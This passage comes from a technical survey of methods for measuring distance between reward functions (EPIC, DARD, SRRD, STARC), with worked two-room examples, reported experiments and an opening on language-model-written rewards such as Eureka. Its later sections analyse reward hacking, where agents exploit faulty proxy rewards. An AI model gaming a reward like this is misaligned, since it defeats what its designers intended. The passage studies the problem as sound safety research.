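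The last term can still include impossible moves, because S'' follows s' rather than S'. Suppose an agent in a corridor can move one position left or right, or stay where it is, at each step, and it moves from position 5 to 6. S' is then 4, 5 or 6, and S'' is 5, 6 or 7. Three of the nine pairs are too far apart for a single step, the farthest being 4 to 7. In a corridor of 100 positions, EPIC would also include the move from 1 to 100. DARD's impossible moves are much closer to real ones, so a learned reward is more likely to assign them sensible values.

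### A locked door

Closeness offers no protection in a very small world. In the two-room example, suppose again that the door locks behind the agent when it enters room 1. A learned reward has the correct value for the three possible moves but an arbitrary one for the move from room 1 to room 0, where the true reward is 0. The learned and true rewards agree on everything the agent can do, so their distance in this environment should be zero. If both rooms are equally likely in EPIC's averages, and the coverage distribution contains the three possible moves equally often, the distances are:

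| Learned value of the impossible move | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| −10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

DARD does better than EPIC in one case and worse in the other. The impossible move enters DARD's calculation only through the last term, when the agent stays in room 0, but because there are only three moves, this is enough to distort the correlation. The method therefore relies on learned rewards being roughly right just outside their training data, and only experiments can establish whether they are.

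### Bouncing balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In the first, an agent heads for a goal while avoiding randomly moving balls, much as a car avoids other traffic. EPIC's averages would include transitions in which all the balls jump to new positions in a single step. In the second, a robot arm moves its tip to a target.

They compared the true reward with five others. One was a shaped version. Another matched the shaped version on possible moves but returned random noise on impossible ones. They trained two more by regression on the shaped reward's values, one using real transitions and the other using transitions with shuffled actions and next states, like those in EPIC's averages. The last came from simulated preferences between short trajectories. They then trained policies on every reward and measured their returns under the true one. These are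 the results for a coverage distribution of random actions:

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: true return | Arm: DARD | Arm: EPIC | Arm: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled moves | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
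| Regression, real moves | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In the balls task, the reward learned by ordinary regression had an EPIC distance of 0.690 from the true reward, almost the 0.71 expected of unrelated rewards, even though the learned reward trained a good policy. Training on shuffled moves cut the distance to 0.014, which confirms that impossible moves caused the error. This remedy is rarely available because it requires correct rewards for moves that never happen.

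The balls task is a weak test of whether DARD predicts performance, because all the policies did fairly well. The policy trained on the true reward did worst, even though that reward has a distance of zero. The true reward is sparse, and shaping probably made the other rewards easier to learn from.

The arm provides a better test. The preference reward trained a bad policy, yet it had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than the regression reward did. DARD gave the correct order with both random actions and expert runs as the coverage distribution. With expert runs, the distances were 0.184 for regression and 0.251 for preferences. With random actions, they were 0.050 and 0.064, a gap of only 0.014, although the policies had returns of 82.3 and 32.8. An evaluator who didn't know the returns would have had little reason to accept one reward and reject the other based on that gap.

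The researchers also generated 128 rewards for the arm by randomly weighting its distance from the target, the size of its actions and a bonus for reaching the target. Policies trained on rewards with small DARD distances generally earned high returns. Much of this pattern came from the sign of the bonus, since a negative bonus taught the arm to avoid the target. Some rewards with small distances still led to poor policies, mostly because they were so sparse that the arm needed more training.

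### When the transition model is wrong

In the experiments above, DARD used the simulator or a simple physical approximation of it. Replacing these with a trained neural network usually made little difference, partly because DARD predicts only a step or two ahead, so errors have little chance to build up. The exception was the arm with expert runs, where the distance for the preference reward fell from 0.251 to 0.210. The network slightly overestimated the arm's movements, so its predictions put the arm's tip clearly outside the target more often. The rewards agreed better there than at the target's edge, which made them look more alike than they were.

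An error like this could hide a serious fault. Wulfe and colleagues describe a transition model for driving that never predicts a collision because its training data contain so few. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions could then appear equivalent. DARD would still separate them if the coverage distribution contained collisions, because its formula starts with the actual reward for each sampled transition.

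DARD can also fail when the transition model is good. On the PointMaze task from the EPIC study, the DARD distance between a reward learned by regression and the true reward was 0.195 with random runs and 0.480 with expert runs, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. The agent moves only a short distance at each step, so all the moves available from one place have nearly the same reward. Suppose these rewards range from −5.00 to −4.98, and the learned reward is wrong by up to 0.02. DARD subtracts the local average, which removes most of the reward and leaves differences no larger than the errors. Making each time step five times as long reduced the DARD distances to 0.016 and 0.048.

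### A changed environment

EPIC includes impossible moves because they may become possible. In the locked-door example, suppose the learned reward for returning to room 0 is 10. If somebody unlocks the door, an agent trained on that reward will shuttle between the rooms, so a warning from EPIC would have been justified. If the learned reward is −10, unlocking the door does no harm because the agent still prefers to stay in room 1. The EPIC distance is 0.62 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the dangerous error from the harmless one.

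DARD assumes that the environment will work the same way after deployment. This is reasonable for a robot arm, whose joints will still have to move continuously, but less so for a robot that may move to a building with different doors. An evaluator who expects a particular change can include it in the transition model and recalculate the distance. This doesn't help with unexpected changes, which EPIC covers only by treating every conceivable transition as relevant.

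DARD's assumption fits, for example, the task of checking a reward that engineers regularly retrain on new data. They can measure the new version's distance from the previous one, which they know works well. A large distance would be a reason to inspect the transitions on which the versions differ before deploying the new one.

### The three-state cycle

In the paper introducing the later STARC family of distance measures, Skalse and colleagues object that DARD, unlike EPIC, has no proven regret bound.

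They also object that DARD's standard form, unlike EPIC's, changes the original reward by more than shaping and a constant. Its last term depends on s and s' together, which no potential-based bonus can do, so it is unclear whether the standard form keeps the original ranking or whether a distance of zero always means two rewards are equivalent. Applying DARD's formula a second time can also change the result.

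A counterexample to DARD has three states, and the agent always moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3 and back to state 1, whatever action it takes. Two reward functions give zero for all these moves. For impossible moves, one gives 1 for the first of two actions and 0 for the second, while the other does the reverse. Every policy has a return of zero under both rewards, so the distance between them should be zero, but DARD gives a positive one. With γ = 0.9 and all states and actions equally likely, the DARD distance is 0.998, about what it would be for opposite rewards.

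This calculation uses a definition of DARD that draws s and s' independently, so the coverage distribution includes impossible moves. Wulfe and colleagues sampled real transitions instead. With only real transitions, both standard forms in the cycle are zero everywhere, so their correlation is undefined. The criticism still holds because the locked-door example produces a false distance using only possible moves.

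Skalse and colleagues also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of randomly generated rewards in small environments. DARD had a correlation of 0.782 with regret, hardly better than EPIC's 0.778. These rewards were not learned from data, so the test did not cover the problem DARD was designed to solve.

### When most transitions are missing

Sometimes an evaluator cannot query a reward function and has only a record of rewards for steps someone took, such as a game log. The values for impossible moves are then missing rather than just unreliable. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, call this transition sparsity. It differs from a sparse reward, whose values are known but mostly zero.

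A 10 × 10 grid has 100 states, and so at least 100 × 100 = 10,000 conceivable transitions from a current state to a next state. An agent that moves one cell up, down, left or right can make fewer than 400 of them. A small sample of the agent's moves will include even fewer.

Missing transitions prevent EPIC from removing shaping completely. Suppose there are eight states, and a designer gives one of them a potential of 10, which lowers every reward for leaving it by 10. If the sample contains all eight moves from that state, EPIC's average also falls by 10 and cancels the shaping. If it contains only two, their total falls by 20, but the usual estimate still divides by eight, so the average falls by only 2.5. The other 7.5 remains in the standard form and is called residual shaping.

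In a simulation with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues shaped the same constant reward 1,000 times with random potentials between −20 and 20. The standard form should have been zero each time. EPIC's estimate of this form for one transition had a standard deviation of 0 when no transitions were missing from the sample, 2.84 when a third were missing, and 7.36 when 77 per cent were missing.

Dividing by the number of sampled moves only partly solves the problem, because the average also includes the potentials of the next states. With a complete sample, these potentials add the same amount for every starting state, which does not affect correlation, but with an incomplete sample the amount varies from state to state.

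### What the extra terms do

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses six sets of states taken from the sample. S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₂ those that follow s, leaving out states where an episode ends. S₃ contains every starting state in the sample, and S₄ every next state. S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. The standard form is:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

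The first three averages combine DARD's nearby moves with an average over the whole sample, as in EPIC. On their own, they would leave some shaping behind because the sets of next states differ. The other four remove it:

| Extra term | Leftover shaping it cancels | New shaping it adds |
|---|---|---|
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₁) | γ³Φ(S₅) |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | −γ²Φ(S₄) | −γ³Φ(S₅) |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₃) | γ²Φ(S₆) |
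| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | −γΦ(S₂) | −γ²Φ(S₆) |

The new shaping cancels within each pair of rows. The weak points are the moves from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, since the sample may contain few of them. It should contain some, because S₂ is part of S₃ and real moves lead from S₂ to S₆, while S₁ is part of S₄ and real moves lead from S₁ to S₅.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the residual shaping relative to the largest possible size of the standard form. If M is the largest absolute potential and Z the largest absolute reward, the limits are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD. These limits support SRRD less than they appear to, because the proof allows the same worst-case residual shaping, 2M, for all three measures. It then divides 2M by Z times the number of terms that remain, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. SRRD has the lowest limit because it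 has the most terms, but extra terms need not make the actual standard form any larger. The proof also assumes that the sample includes nearly all the possible transitions that the formulas need.

### Recognising equivalent rewards

Tests of the measures compared a reward with a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was zero. The transitions were sampled on a 20 × 20 grid and in a simplified bouncing-balls task. When the agent sometimes jumped to a random state, SRRD approached zero with fewer samples than DARD, and DARD usually did better than EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC was hardly better than correlating the raw rewards, and SRRD was clearly the best.

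Every pair in this test was equivalent, so a measure that always returned zero would have scored perfectly. On a 15 × 15 grid with a reward learned from demonstrations, SRRD gave a distance of about 0.58 between two shaped versions of the same reward, even when the sample included every possible move. EPIC and DARD gave between 0.63 and 0.70. All these values are closer to 0.71, the distance for unrelated rewards, than to the correct value of zero.

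SRRD's advantage also depends on the rewards differing mainly by shaping. Adding random noise to the rewards reduced this advantage. With noise up to five times the largest reward, all three measures did about as well as correlating the raw values.

Another option is to estimate the missing rewards with a regression model. This improved all three measures when the reward was a polynomial in the agent's position and action, but worsened them when the reward was random or followed a sine wave.

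### Identifying agents by their rewards

A second experiment tested whether the measures could separate different rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues took sets of trajectories from agents with different behaviour and assigned a reward function to each set, either by hand or with one of three methods that infer rewards from behaviour. To identify the agent behind an unlabelled reward, they found the closest labelled rewards and chose the most common label among them. With hand-specified rewards, the percentages of correct labels were:

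| Domain | Raw correlation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 69.8 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| Bouncing balls | 46.5 | 47.3 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Drone combat | 67.1 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 73.9 |
| StarCraft II, a strategy game | 65.5 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game | 66.4 | 70.1 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| Robot manipulation | 78.2 | 80.3 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| Hospital records | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 59.2 |

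For the hospital records, the "agents" were five groups of patients with different types of illness. Always choosing the largest group would have been right for 46 per cent of the patients.

SRRD outperformed EPIC by an average of 5.5 percentage points with these rewards and 3.2 points with inferred ones. The researchers suggest that inferred rewards may differ in ways other than potential-based shaping, and SRRD was not designed to remove those other differences.

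SRRD scored highest in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type. DARD scored highest in three, including one set of inferred StarCraft II rewards (78.1 to 77.0 per cent), and EPIC in two, including one set for drone combat (77.7 to 76.7). SRRD's lead was statistically significant in 22 comparisons with EPIC and 24 with DARD. Those counts may be too high, because each test used 200 trials, which presumably reused the same data in domains with a fixed dataset.

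SRRD and DARD can also require much more computation than EPIC. EPIC calculates its overall average once, while the other two average over pairs of states separately for each transition. With 100 transitions and 100 sampled combinations of state and action, EPIC needs about 10,000 reward values and the others need about a million. Wulfe and colleagues limited this number by sampling only 16 or 64 actions at each step.

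Recognising an agent from its reward is also a different task from predicting how well a policy trained on that reward will do, and neither SRRD experiment measured regret. DARD has no regret bound. Nyanhongo and colleagues give one for SRRD, but it assumes that starting states and next states have the same distribution. It has the same form as EPIC's, with a constant of 32 instead of 16, so the same distance gives a bound twice as large.

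## STARC: distances tied to the worst loss a wrong reward can cause

An early workshop paper, *A general framework for reward function distances*, criticised EPIC and DARD as ad hoc designs that consider only some of the harmless changes to a reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore first decided what a distance between rewards should guarantee, then described a family of measures that guarantee it. They call the family STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison).

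### Soundness and completeness

Let R₁ be the right reward and R₂ the wrong one. Suppose training on R₂ replaces an agent's policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that has at least as high a return under R₂. The loss in expected return under R₁ is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), and the worst-case regret is the largest loss over all such pairs of policies. Skalse and colleagues measure this regret relative to the gap between the highest and lowest expected returns that any policy can have under R₁, because a loss of 1 is serious if returns run from 0 to 2 but trivial if they run from 0 to 1,000.

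In the two-room example, an agent that optimizes the faulty reward perfectly loses 0.67 out of a range of 2, or a third. The worst-case loss is half the range. One policy that gives this loss goes to room 1 and stays there, and the other leaves room 0 two times in three and always comes straight back. Both policies have a return of 1 under the faulty reward, so training on it could replace the first with the second, and the true return would fall from 2 to 1. Unlike the regret in EPIC's original bound, this definition of regret covers training that stops short of the optimum.

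A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all such pairs of policies,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (range of R₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

It is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some such pair of policies has a loss of at least

L × (range of R₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The constants can depend on the environment but not on the rewards. A small value of a sound distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and a large value of a complete distance guarantees a large one, so a complete distance gives no false alarms. Gleave and colleagues showed that no distance can provide a lower bound of this kind on worst-case regret for every environment, so STARC measures take the environment into account.

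### Which rewards rank policies the same way

A complete distance must be zero whenever two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank policies identically in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and redistribution over next states. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same.

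Suppose a robot steps onto a wet floor. It gets across 80 per cent of the time and slips the other 20 per cent.

| Reward function | Getting across | Slipping | Average for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 4 |

Reward C is equivalent to the other two even though it gives a reward only for slipping. The robot can choose only whether to step onto the floor, not what happens next, and the step is worth 4 under all three rewards, so each policy has the same expected return under all of them. If somebody dries the floor and the robot always gets across, the step is worth 10, 5 and 0, and the rewards are no longer equivalent. An outcome with a probability of zero doesn't affect the expected return, so its reward can be anything.

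All three changes appear in the two rooms if the door locks behind the agent when it enters room 1. Doubling the faulty reward and then shaping it with a potential of −2 in room 1 and 0 in room 0 gives the true reward for every possible move: 2 − 1 = 1 for entering room 1, 0 − 1 + 2 = 1 for staying there, and 0 for staying in room 0. The two functions differ only on the move from room 1 to room 0, which the locked door makes impossible. In this environment, the faulty reward therefore ranks every policy correctly, including the random ones.

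### Building the measure

A STARC measure has three steps, and its designer has some choice in each. The first is canonicalisation, which has to remove both shaping and redistribution. The version that Skalse and colleagues recommend for practical use is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). It needs one fixed policy π, which can be as simple as choosing actions at random, and the value function V(s), the expected return from state s under that policy. The standard form is

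c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S') − V(s)],

where S' is a next state drawn from the environment. The result is the same for every s'. It measures how much the agent gains by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage of the action.

Shaping cancels because it lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s). The reward changes by γΦ(S') − Φ(s), γV(S') changes by −γΦ(S'), and −V(s) changes by Φ(s). Redistribution has no effect because it doesn't change the reward's average over S'.

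In the original two rooms, a policy that moves at random has a value of 1 in both rooms under the true reward. Going to room 1, or staying there, therefore has an advantage of 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Under the faulty reward, the values are 0.75 in room 0 and 0.25 in room 1. Going to room 1 has an advantage of 1 + 0.125 − 0.75 = 0.375, but staying there has an advantage of 0 + 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125, which is negative because of the designer's mistake.

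The second step divides each standard form by its size, which removes differences in scale. The third measures the distance between the results. Both steps can use straight-line length, and halving the distance then puts it on EPIC's scale from 0 to 1. The faulty reward is 0.53 from the true one, the same as its EPIC distance with uniform coverage, because STARC's and EPIC's standard forms are the same when the agent can choose every move and its choice always succeeds.

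Once the door locks, the STARC distance of the faulty reward falls to 0, as the theorem requires, while its EPIC distance stays at 0.53. STARC also gives 0 for the learned reward with a wrong value on the locked move. For that reward, EPIC gave 0.62 and DARD gave 0.15 or 0.81, depending on that wrong value.

The next table compares the distance with regret when the door is open. The first three rewards give 1 for entering room 1 and differ in what they give for staying. The table shows regret as a share of the range.

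| Reward | STARC distance | Worst-case regret | Regret of its optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for staying | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 for staying | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Nothing for staying | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Opposite of the true reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Worst-case regret rises with the distance, and their ratio stays between about 0.95 and 1.3. The optimal policy's regret is zero for the first two rewards because staying is still optimal under them. An evaluator who trusts the learning algorithm to find the optimum may prefer that last column, and for them even a sound and complete distance raises false alarms. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures.

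### The angle between two rewards

In the geometric argument about hackable rewards, each policy was a point whose coordinates are discounted counts of the actions it takes. In the two-room example, a policy that starts in room 0 can be described by the discounted number of times it enters room 1 from room 0 and the discounted number of times it stays in room 1. The policy that goes to room 1 and stays there is the point (1, 1), the one that shuttles between the rooms is (1.33, 0), and the one that never leaves room 0 is (0, 0). Every other policy lies on or inside the triangle between these points. The true return is the sum of the two counts, and the faulty return is the first count.

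Each reward is therefore a direction across the triangle. The faulty return stays the same along any vertical line, so the worst case is between the two ends of the longest vertical line in the triangle. That line runs from (1, 1) down to (1, 0). The point (1, 0) is the policy that leaves room 0 two times in three and always comes back.

A reward function for the two rooms consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Shaping and redistribution account for six of the eight dimensions, leaving two that affect the policy ordering. Larger environments have the same structure, so a reward function for a 25-cell grid with four actions has 2,500 numbers but only 75 dimensions that affect the ordering. Canonicalisation removes the other dimensions, and normalisation then removes scale, leaving only the direction. In the two rooms, the standard forms of the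 true and faulty rewards are 63 degrees apart.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC measure is both sound and complete. The proof of soundness resembles that of EPIC's regret bound: if two standardised rewards differ only slightly on every transition, no policy's returns can differ much. Completeness comes from the geometry. The points for all policies form a solid shape, so there is room inside it for a small ball. Some diameter of this ball joins two policies with equal returns under R₂, and their returns under R₁ differ by

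diameter × size of R₁ × sin(angle between R₁ and R₂).

The loss increases with the angle up to 90 degrees. At wider angles, at least a fixed share of the range can be lost.

Any two sound and complete distances, d and d', agree up to constant factors. Completeness makes worst-case regret, as a share of the range, at least L × d, and soundness makes it at most U' × d'. So d is at most U'/L times d', and swapping d and d' gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody can improve on STARC without losing some of its desirable properties.

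That conclusion holds for the guarantees but is less informative about practice, because constant factors can be large. If d can be anywhere from a hundredth of d' to a hundred times d', the two may rank a set of learned rewards quite differently. The proofs show that the constants exist but do not estimate them for realistic tasks, so an evaluator who measures a distance of 0.1 cannot convert it into a percentage of lost return.

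### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC removes shaping but not redistribution, and this can hide the difference between two opposite rewards. Take the two rooms with the lock and consider these rewards:

| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 0 to room 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stay in room 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Room 1 to room 0 (impossible) | 100 | 100 |

Reward A ranks policies by how readily they go to room 1, and reward B ranks them in the reverse order. The best policy under B never leaves room 0, which is the worst policy under A, so optimizing B causes the largest possible regret under A. But both rewards give 100 for the move that never happens, and this shared value dominates both standard forms. With all four moves equally common in the coverage distribution, the EPIC distance is 0.016. Raising the shared value to 1,000 lowers the EPIC distance to 0.0016, and larger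 values bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The STARC distance is 1 regardless of the shared value.

Restricting the coverage distribution to the three possible moves doesn't fix this. The impossible move still enters EPIC's averages, and the distance is 0.023.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem exists in every environment, even one without impossible moves. For example, if an action has two equally likely outcomes, two rewards can both assign 1,000 to one outcome and −1,000 to the other. These values cancel on average, so they don't affect any policy's expected return, but they can still dominate the correlation. Something similar could happen by accident if two designers both add a huge penalty for an event that their simulator never produces.

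EPIC's regret bound still holds in this example, but at about 102 it is far above the largest possible regret of 2. The bound is a constant times the distance times the typical size of reward A, including its values on impossible moves. When the shared value is 100, the typical size is about 50 and the distance is 0.016, so their product is 0.8. When the shared value is 1,000, the typical size is ten times as large and the distance is a tenth as large, so the product and the bound stay the same.

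The STARC paper extends this bound from optimal policies to all pairs of policies, with a constant that works for every environment. If the rewards have a known, moderate size, an EPIC distance near zero therefore guarantees a small regret in absolute terms. But it doesn't guarantee that the regret is small compared with the range of returns the agent could earn, because that range can be much smaller than the reward values.

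EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose one reward gives 1 if a particular action in a particular state leaves the agent there and 0.1 if it moves the agent elsewhere, a second swaps these numbers, and both give 0 for everything else. Under both rewards, a policy does better the more often it takes that action in that state, so they rank all policies identically whatever the transition probabilities. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.5 and uniform coverage, their EPIC distance is 0.74, slightly more than for unrelated rewards.

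STARC measures, like DARD, assume the environment will not change, so the distance of 0 for the faulty reward holds only while the door locks. Skalse and colleagues answer that an evaluator can use the transitions of the environment where the agent will work. The bound from Gleave and colleagues still applies to unforeseen changes, although it may be too loose to help.

### Random environments

To test how well the measures predict regret, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 environments, each with 32 states and four actions. Each action could lead to about five states on average. In each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards. They moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the reward at each step with the first. This produced 49,152 pairs with distances from small to large, the same pairs used in the comparison of DARD with EPIC.

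They tested 222 distance measures, formed by combining different ways to canonicalise, normalise and compare rewards. These are some of the correlations with regret:

| Canonicalisation | Straight-line length | Best version tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With Euclidean length, EPIC's distance accounted for about 61 per cent of the variation in regret and STARC's for about 73 per cent. VAL also beat EPIC in 40 of 42 otherwise identical combinations. The advantage shrinks when the other measures use their best versions. For both EPIC and DARD, that version weights each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions don't affect the comparison. The best measure, with a correlation of 0.876 with regret, combined such weights with a version of VAL that removes shaping but not redistribution,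 so it is not a STARC measure.

The choice of how to measure length also mattered within the STARC family. Correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, even though the theorem shows that all these measures are equivalent up to constant factors. An evaluator therefore still has to choose among them.

The test probably understates the difference between STARC and EPIC. Each reward had random values on both possible and impossible moves, and moving from one reward to another in equal steps changed both sets of values together. Differences on impossible moves, which affect EPIC, could therefore indicate differences on possible ones. The test did not include pairs like rewards A and B, whose differences on possible moves don't match their differences on impossible ones. It also measured regret only between optimal policies and averaged the losses in both directions, so the correlations do not test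 the worst-case guarantee directly.

### A robot arm and the cost of estimating values

In environments as small as these, an evaluator can calculate STARC distances exactly. Skalse and colleagues also tried STARC on Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, where positions and speeds vary continuously and the value function has to come from a neural network. The true reward penalised distance from the target and large actions. They estimated its distance from four other rewards, this time on a scale from 0 to 2, where unrelated rewards are 1.41 apart:

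| Reward | Estimated distance | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Opposite of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but an equivalent reward should have a distance of 0, not 0.90. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise always increases the distance because the calculation adds up absolute values. This cannot be the full explanation, because the estimate for the opposite reward, 1.71, is too low. Noise that weakens the correlation would explain both errors. A distance of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 instead of 1, and a distance of 1.71 corresponds to a correlation of −0.46 instead of −1, so both estimates have moved towards 1.41, the distance at zero correlation.

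Although the estimates put the rewards in the correct order, an evaluator with a single learned reward and an estimate of 0.90 could not tell whether the reward was perfect or seriously wrong. The paper's appendix describes a reward that matches the true one on possible moves and is random elsewhere. Its distance would have tested STARC's main advantage over EPIC, but the published results do not include it.

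Nyanhongo and colleagues object to having to estimate the value function. The estimation is iterative, and they say it can take about as much computation as some methods of finding the best policy. They find such a step somewhat contradictory in a method meant to avoid training, and designed SRRD without it.

Skalse and colleagues had already argued that VAL takes little computation, because it uses a fixed policy instead of searching for a good one, and the evaluator can choose a policy whose values are easy to estimate. In a small environment, an exact calculation takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions. In a large one, the evaluator needs only samples of the environment's transitions, not a formula for them. The value function can also come from a different environment designed to make the calculation easy, because any function calculated this way cancels shaping.

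This deals well with policy search, which is often the unreliable part of training. A fixed policy also lets an evaluator reuse the same runs for every reward. But an accurate estimate still takes work, and Reacher is a small task by current standards. VAL also needs samples from the environment, so it can't be used in the setting SRRD addresses, where an evaluator has only a record of past rewards.

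### When a proxy can never be gamed

A STARC distance of zero means that two rewards order policies the same way. A designer might accept a weaker match, in which the proxy ties some policies that the true reward ranks differently but never reverses their order. An earlier paper on reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues proves that no useful proxy of this kind exists over the set of all policies.

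The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that a competent agent would learn. It covers any set that contains at least one policy along with every small variation of it. Examples include the set of all policies within 1 per cent of the best proxy return and the set of all policies that take one action at least 95 per cent of the time in each state. If a proxy never reverses the true ranking within such a set, and neither reward is constant there, the two rank all the policies in the set identically.

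For any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, however, there is always a proxy that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently but never reverses their order. The paper illustrates this with the same two rooms, with the agent equally likely to start in either. If the agent never acts at random, it has four policies: always go to room 0, always go to room 1, stay put, or switch rooms at every step. Only 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings of these policies can come from a reward function. Suppose a reward gives 3 for moving to room 1, 2 for moving back, 1 for staying in room 1 and 0 for staying in room 0. Switching then returns 5, always going to room 1 returns 3, and the other two policies tie at 1. This reward is a safe proxy for a designer who otherwise has the same ranking but slightly prefers staying put to always going to room 0.

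It stops being safe once the agent can randomise, as most agents do during training. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. They also admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that training is unlikely to find. For example, solving climate change would score badly on a dishwashing robot's proxy reward and very well on human values, but a robot learning to wash dishes will not do it by accident.

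*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. It starts with a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. In the two rooms, shuttling has a true return of 1.33, so the faulty reward is not hackable relative to a policy that moves at random, which returns 1, but is hackable relative to one that always enters room 1 and stays there 90 per cent of the time, which returns 1.90. This definition shows whether training reduced the true return below the reference policy's, which is often what a company updating a working system needs to know, but it doesn't measure how much better the right reward would have done.

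### Low error on the data

People who train a reward model usually check its average error on data it has not seen. Skalse and colleagues object that a low error guarantees accuracy only on similar data, and that an agent optimising the reward will produce different data.

Suppose someone collects data in the two rooms from an agent that nearly always stays in room 1, so that only one move in 1,000 goes from room 1 to room 0. A learned reward is correct on all other moves but gives 2 instead of 0 for that one, so its average error is 0.002. Under this reward, shuttling returns 2.67 and staying returns 2, so an agent trained on it will shuttle and lose a third of the true range. If the move were rarer, the average error would be smaller but the loss would be the same.

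A low enough average error does guarantee low regret if the data include every possible move. If the average error is ε and the rarest move has frequency f, the error on any single move is at most ε/f. With γ = 0.5, the error in any policy's return is then at most 2ε/f, and regret is at most 4ε/f. When f is 0.001, keeping regret below a tenth of the range requires an average error below 0.00005, a fortieth of the error in the example.

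This learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the original faulty reward, though its returns from room 0 are twice as large. Its STARC distance from the true reward is therefore also 0.53, no matter how rarely the bad move appears in the data.

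## Rewards written by language models, and what EPIC shows about them

A reward function is usually a few dozen lines of code, so a language model can write one and then refine it by trial and error, as practitioners do by hand. Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is an influential system that works this way.

### Writing, training and revising

Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the environment's source code, but no existing reward. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one, scores the policies with a separate task metric, such as the success rate, and keeps the reward whose policy scored highest. It then gives GPT-4 that reward and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and asks for 16 revisions. Each search runs for five rounds. The record helps GPT-4 work out which term to change, which it can't tell from the score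 alone. Without this record, Eureka's average score relative to human-written rewards fell by 28.6 per cent.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one such round, with eight candidate rewards for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent. The language model then revised the best reward, using the record of its terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it.

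Eureka's rewards beat those written by the benchmarks' designers on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. The comparison used the same task metric that had guided Eureka's search, which favoured Eureka, but the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. The search and the final test used the same algorithm, so the result doesn't show whether Eureka's rewards would work well with a different one, which is a concern given the Hungry-Thirsty experiments.

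A task metric can also miss what people want. Eureka compared two simulated humanoid runners, one trained with the method's best reward and the other with a reward that GPT-4 had revised using a person's comments. The second was a little slower but steadier, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

### How written rewards fail

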